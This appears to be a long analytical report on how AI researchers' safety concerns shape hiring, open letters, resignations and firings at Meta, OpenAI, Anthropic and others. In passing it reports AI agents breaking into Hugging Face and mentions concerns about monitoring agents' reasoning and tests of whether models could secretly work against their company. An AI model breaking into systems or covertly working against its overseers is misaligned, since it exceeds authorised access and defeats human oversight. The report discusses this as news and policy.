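Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025, two to three months after the Journal reported his refusal. Thinking Machines said he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons", according to Reuters, which could not immediately verify the move. Press reports later gave his pay at Meta as $1.5 billion over six years, the same as the offer he had refused. Either Meta hired him without raising its offer or reporters reused the old figure. The start-up's prospects may have changed his mind. Its first product came out that month and disappointed people who had expected more from its $2 billion in funding, according to Verdict.

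Matt Deitke joined Meta after first turning down $125 million. Zuckerberg then met him in person and doubled the offer to $250 million, with $100 million guaranteed in the first year, according to Oneindia. If Deitke meant his first answer, the lowest offer he would have accepted was somewhere between the two sums. Few other cases give a range for what Meta had to pay to change someone's mind, but there is no sign that his hesitation had anything to do with safety.

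Three more Thinking Machines co-founders left within a year, all for OpenAI. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned there in January 2026 with the researcher Sam Schoenholz, amid reports that the start-up accused the two founders of "unethical conduct". Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, suggest that they may have preferred "the bird in hand" to a young company's uncertain future. Metz moved to Meta that August.

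Lilian Weng left in the summer of 2026, saying that being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. A few days later, The Information reported, according to Axios, that she would return to OpenAI to study recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. When Engels explained his move to METR, he named this research as one of his main worries.

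It is unclear whether Zoph, Metz or Weng had received offers from Meta in 2025, so their departures may not reverse earlier refusals. But they weaken the idea that devotion to the start-up's mission kept its staff there. They also show that a company's refusal to sell does little to stop its people from leaving. Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, joined Meta after the company refused to sell itself.

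The Journal's count of OpenAI staff who had joined Meta rose from at least ten to more than 20 in the first half of August. The Journal may have missed some of the additional people earlier, but others may have turned Meta down or not replied until it improved its offer.

### Which refusals become public

While Meta was still recruiting from their companies, Amodei, Altman and Mann all talked about employees who had refused offers. Their employees were among the audience, and hearing that colleagues had turned down large offers may have made it easier for them to do the same. None of the three executives had a reason to mention people who were close to accepting.

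Journalists repeated such claims with small changes. TechRepublic credits Wired with reporting that nobody at Thinking Machines had taken an offer. BGR's *Thinking Machines Lab AI Engineers Refused Meta's $1 Billion Hiring Offers*, citing a Times of India version, attributes the statement to Murati, so its readers would think the employer had confirmed it.

A refusal is also hard to define. Suppose a company writes to 100 researchers at a rival lab. Seventy ignore the message, 30 receive an offer, and 20 of those join. The rival can truthfully say that 80 of the 100 stayed, and the company can say that two-thirds of its offers succeeded. Meta's recruiting from OpenAI, with more than 100 approaches and more than 20 hires, may have followed a similar pattern.

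Acceptances attract attention when the recruit is famous, but others go almost unnoticed. Renbarger and Weber heard from unnamed sources that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had won over an intern with a $20 million package. They don't name the intern or any employer that might have been outbid.

Offers that a company never makes are even harder to count. Recruiters have little reason to pursue a safety researcher who has publicly criticised their lab, so the people most certain to refuse may never get an offer. Other researchers are hard for recruiters to find. Safe Superintelligence hires mostly little-known people and discourages them from naming the company on LinkedIn, partly to keep rivals from poaching them.

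## Surveys, open letters and resignations

The researchers whose refusals reached the press are a tiny part of the workforce, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone employ about 26,000 people. Surveys and open letters cover many more people but are weaker evidence of what those people would do. Answering a survey risks nothing, signing a letter may annoy an employer, and resigning can mean giving up shares worth millions of dollars.

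### What researchers tell surveys

In a survey of machine-learning researchers in the autumn of 2019, 68% said AI safety should have more priority than it did at the time. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey.

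The survey described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would oppose. A 2016 survey defined it more narrowly, as research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than making systems more capable, and 47% of its respondents wanted that research given higher priority. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the change in definition may explain some of the rise in support.

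*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had recently published AI research. About 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, according to DailyAI, which reproduces the group's summary. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction, or something similar, at 5% or more. Between a third and a half put it above 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Many researchers evidently think their field could end in catastrophe and still work in it, so their beliefs about risk are a poor guide to which jobs they would refuse.

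One question in the 2019 survey came closer to measuring what researchers would give up for their views. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents who opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Of these, 75% said they would avoid working on it and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. This second group made up 31% of everyone surveyed, more than the 20% who are safety-minded in the invented pool of 1,000 researchers.

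However, the question combined resigning with threatening to resign, and threatening is much easier. Weapons designed to kill are also a clearer moral case than a rushed safety test. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, where few people expect their employer to start building such weapons. The share of lab researchers who would resign over carelessness is therefore probably well below 31%.

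Researchers in the same survey also rated how far they trusted particular organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than the other companies, and trusted Facebook, now Meta, least of the American ones. Meta therefore had a poor reputation among researchers six years before its 2025 hiring campaign, which fits the idea that it was already paying extra to hire people because of its reputation. But the question was about trust in general, and Facebook's privacy scandals were recent at the time.

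Respondents with first degrees from China trusted Chinese technology companies more than those with American degrees did. This supports the suspicion that Chinese recruits view Chinese labs differently from Western graders.

In the bell-curve version of the hiring model, many mildly uneasy researchers can cost a mid-sized lab a lot of money. The two surveys suggest that mild unease is common, but neither survey asked researchers to choose between employers, and neither measured whether their unease is worth $1,000 or $200,000 a year to them.

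### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI research, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

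More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed the open letter by the next day, according to Fortune (2026). The programmer Simon Willison quoted a figure of 1,324 on his blog in early August. The breakdown by employer comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list on its first day, which has 1,134 signatures. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) reproduces a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of staff on LinkedIn.

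| Employer | Signatures, first-day copy | Signatures, Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| All others | 18 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, and five times as likely as Google's. Safety-minded people may gather at the lab with the best safety reputation, which would explain the gap, but social pressure could also explain it. Dario Amodei and several co-founders signed, and an Anthropic employee would have seen many close colleagues on the list. Mowshowitz found only xAI conspicuously missing. Its safety-minded staff may have left already, or those who remained may have been afraid to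 sign.

The percentages are rough. The LinkedIn totals include sales and office staff, who make up much of a large company. If half of each lab's staff were technical and only technical staff had signed, the shares would double to about 20% at Anthropic, 7% at OpenAI and 4% at Google. But recruiters and account executives also signed, so the shares would less than double. The Google figure is also slightly too high, because the staff total seems to cover only DeepMind and some signers work elsewhere in Google.

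Signing carried little risk for most people. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, about a quarter, stayed anonymous, preferring that colleagues, future employers or the public not know they had signed.

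The signers also disagreed about what they wanted. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Vie McCoy, who also signed, wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either models that hack companies or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and justified because it let more people sign.

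The signers were probably sincere. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, writes in the blog post *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed because he agreed with the statement and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. But sincere concern does not necessarily keep people from joining a lab with a weak safety reputation. The signers included Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, Dawn Song and Bo Li, who had joined Meta from universities that summer, and Joel Pobar, who had left Anthropic for Meta a year earlier. All four had chosen to work at a company whose overall grade on the AI Safety Index was a D+.

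According to the statement, competition puts every company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Researchers who believe this may blame competition rather than their employer, and see little reason to leave for a more careful lab.

A letter that employers dislike is a better test. In February 2026 more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed one supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its AI be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Their companies were then negotiating with the Pentagon over the same terms. Employees of the two companies added 521 signatures to "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, more than twice as many. The letters cover different subjects, so the employers' attitude may not explain the whole gap. By Trask's staff totals, the February signers were about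 1% of the two workforces.

### Resigning over safety

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 is the kind of departure that supports the talent-discipline argument, because a lab with a better safety reputation gained a researcher OpenAI lost. He was one of eight people known for their safety concerns who left OpenAI within a few months, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI reportedly fired two of the eight for allegedly leaking information. William Saunders, who had worked on Leike's team and resigned that February, later signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee.

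The 2026 resignations followed a different pattern. In February, researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly in the same week (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, 2026). Two more prominent resignations followed in the autumn. Much of the detail about them comes from Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article that relays New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees and an essay in The Atlantic.

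| Researcher | Lab and role | Main concern | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, 2024 | OpenAI, co-led the superalignment team | Safety came second to products | Joined Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | OpenAI, governance researcher | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly near AGI | Forecasts AI's future outside the labs |
| Miles Brundage, 2024 | OpenAI, led policy research | Companies should not check their own work | Founded AVERI, an independent auditing body |
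| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic, led safeguards research | The world faced several crises at once, AI among them | Said he hoped to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | OpenAI, researcher | Advertising in ChatGPT | Announced no move to a rival lab |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic, worked on making models more capable | The race to build self-improving AI | Said he had no idea |
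| David Robinson, October 2026 | OpenAI, responsible for safety reports on new models | Constant releases left no time for basic change | Named no new employer |

Coxon is the most useful case because his job was to make models more powerful. Most people who resign over safety are safety specialists, and a lab can lose them without slowing its main work. Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and left four months later. Huxiu reports that he decided to leave after discussing Anthropic's plans for the coming year with its head of research. He came away thinking that some people there no longer expected government regulation or international cooperation to come in time.

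Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led work on the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 major releases. He argued that labs should run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Instead, he and his colleagues hurried from one launch to the next. His complaint is about safety in the strict sense, while Hitzig's resembles the objection to advertising that kept some OpenAI researchers from joining Meta.

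Two of the four people who resigned in 2026 left Anthropic, the lab with the best grade on the AI Safety Index, and two left OpenAI, which came second. None is known to have joined a rival lab. Jeff Wu has also left both companies. He spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. In his account, OpenAI played down the most extreme risks to emphasise AI's benefits, while Anthropic stressed the dangers and the irresponsibility of its competitors, and both concluded that they should keep building.

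Such departures can hurt careful labs more than careless ones. If half of the 200 safety-minded researchers in the invented pool come to distrust every lab and leave the industry, a careful lab that relied on them for loyal recruits at lower pay has only 100 left to draw on. A careless lab that hires from the other 800 loses nobody. The talent-discipline argument therefore works only if safety-minded researchers think at least one lab is worth working for.

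A careful lab also risks more resignations when it disappoints its staff, because it hired people who care about safety. Anthropic therefore has more reason than xAI to keep its promises. The risk of resignations may be the strongest pressure researchers put on labs, though it did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge.

Press coverage probably exaggerates how many people leave the industry. Someone who moves quietly from OpenAI to Anthropic has little reason to write an essay about it, while someone with no new employer is free to talk. The career records from around 2024, which showed engineers preferring Anthropic to OpenAI, may include many of these quiet moves, but they can't show why people moved.

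### How many would give something up

The lowest estimate comes from public resignations. Two people publicly left each company over safety in 2026, which is 0.04% of Anthropic's staff and 0.02% of OpenAI's. If 20 others left over safety for each one who did so publicly, the shares would still be only about 0.8% and 0.4%.

Resignations don't reflect the views of people who are content with their employer, such as an Anthropic researcher who would never work for xAI. They also leave out safety-minded people who never joined a lab and those who stay at one because they think they can do more good inside. Many of these people signed the petition, but so did people who would sign anything their employer endorsed.

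At least three of the first 1,134 signers, or one in 378, left their jobs over the dangers of AI within about ten weeks: Coxon, Robinson and Josh Engels, who moved from Google DeepMind to METR. The true number is certainly higher, because most departures get no coverage, but most signers evidently stayed.

A reasonable guess is that a few per cent of technical staff at OpenAI and Google, and perhaps one in ten at Anthropic, would give up a job or a large sum of money to avoid a careless lab. The evidence is also consistent with figures half or twice as high. If the share across the industry were 5%, a careless lab could in principle hire 950 of every 1,000 researchers without paying them extra to accept its safety record. The share is surely much higher among alignment researchers, since most of the people known to have resigned over safety worked on safety.

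### Leaving or staying to press for change

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a failing organisation "exit" and staying to argue "voice". The argument that competition for talent disciplines labs is usually about exit, but voice may work better, because a lab has more reason to listen to a hard-to-replace engineer who might leave than to one who has already left.

People who leave also reduce the influence of those who stay. Suppose a careless policy is worth $150 million to a lab, and replacing each researcher who quits costs $10 million. If 20 researchers would quit over the policy, replacing them would cost $200 million, so the lab drops the policy. If ten of the 20 have already resigned over something else, replacing the remaining ten would cost only $100 million, so the lab goes ahead.

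Kokotajlo tried to change OpenAI from inside, but told New York Magazine that its leaders were good at listening to everyone, saying they agreed and then doing nothing. Coxon said that staying at a lab can be a way of coping with helplessness, because watching the next model being trained gives a feeling of control. Researchers who leave can lose status and protection as well as money. One told Kokotajlo that he was now nobody, and asked who would protect him.

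In 2024 OpenAI also required departing staff to sign a promise not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. Transformer reported at the time that he had given up his shares, but New York Magazine says he kept them in the end. He expected to lose a lot of money when he refused, so his refusal is better evidence of conviction than a survey answer.

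Staff have changed their employers' behaviour several times. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse images for the US military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Zhang and colleagues found that 59% of the researchers they surveyed supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

In November 2023, in the most powerful staff revolt at an AI lab, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, whom it had just fired. The board gave way. Transformer notes that Leike, Kokotajlo and two other people who later left OpenAI, all known for their concerns about safety, do not appear to have signed. Employees can force a lab to change course, but in this case the great majority used that power to restore the chief executive whose leadership Leike and Kokotajlo would soon cite as a reason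 to resign.

By autumn 2026, some OpenAI researchers had told Curi that they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

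Researchers have an interest in overstating their influence, and OpenAI denies that they decided the matter. A spokesperson told Curi that debate inside the company was a good thing, but that its policy positions follow from how fast its technology is advancing. Other sources close to the labs said executives were adapting to a political backlash and now wanted to shape rules they regarded as inevitable. That motive would have led OpenAI to support some of the same bills even if its staff had said nothing.

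Someone close to the Trump administration, who was unsympathetic to the researchers, also told Curi that they had "neutered" the company. This source may have been looking for someone to blame, but the claim is stronger evidence than the researchers' own claims of influence. Staff pressure probably did affect OpenAI's political positions. But lobbying is only part of what a lab does, and supporting an audit bill is a smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

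### The October firings

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers who had worked closely with outside safety groups. Tomek Korbak was on the safety team, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. All three had signed "Pacing the Frontier".

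Korbak was the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, work in its offices for six days. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

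Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. He believes the company fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers clearly violated its rules on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described. It denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's statement at length, but OpenAI did not say publicly what information they had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished a serious leak or used a minor one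 as a pretext.

Colleagues may react to the firings in the same way whichever account is true. Wang wrote that everyone still at OpenAI would conclude that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. If she is right, staying to press for change has become riskier, and some researchers will keep quiet or leave. Devin Kim claims that xAI fired him after he complained about safety, which would be a similar case if true. In both cases, the safety-minded researchers did not choose to leave, so the lab may have seen losing them as a benefit.

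Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors to examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms unacceptable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord on AI safety, so politics and Anthropic's earlier pledge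 may have influenced them more than pressure from OpenAI's own staff did.

### OpenAI's hiring after the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face attack damaged OpenAI's safety reputation as suddenly and publicly as the Grok scandals damaged xAI's, so it is a similar test of whether such damage hurts hiring. The evidence so far consists of individual cases, which don't suggest a general move to safer labs. Engels refused both OpenAI and Anthropic, Luke Metz left OpenAI for Meta, and Lilian Weng was reportedly returning to OpenAI.

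The OpenAI investor who urged chief executives to prioritise safety may have known of particular people thinking of leaving. Career records will take longer to show an effect. Zeki's latest figures date from August, when many people who would later leave had probably not yet decided to. Recruits who started in September may have accepted their offers before the attack.

OpenAI's competitors also had a bad autumn. If researchers came to distrust all the labs at once, OpenAI could still hire as easily as its rivals.

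Any harm to hiring would probably appear first among safety staff. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its agents and stricter testing rules, and it needs specialists in alignment and oversight to make these work. These specialists are the most likely to have been put off by the attack and to know the three researchers OpenAI fired.
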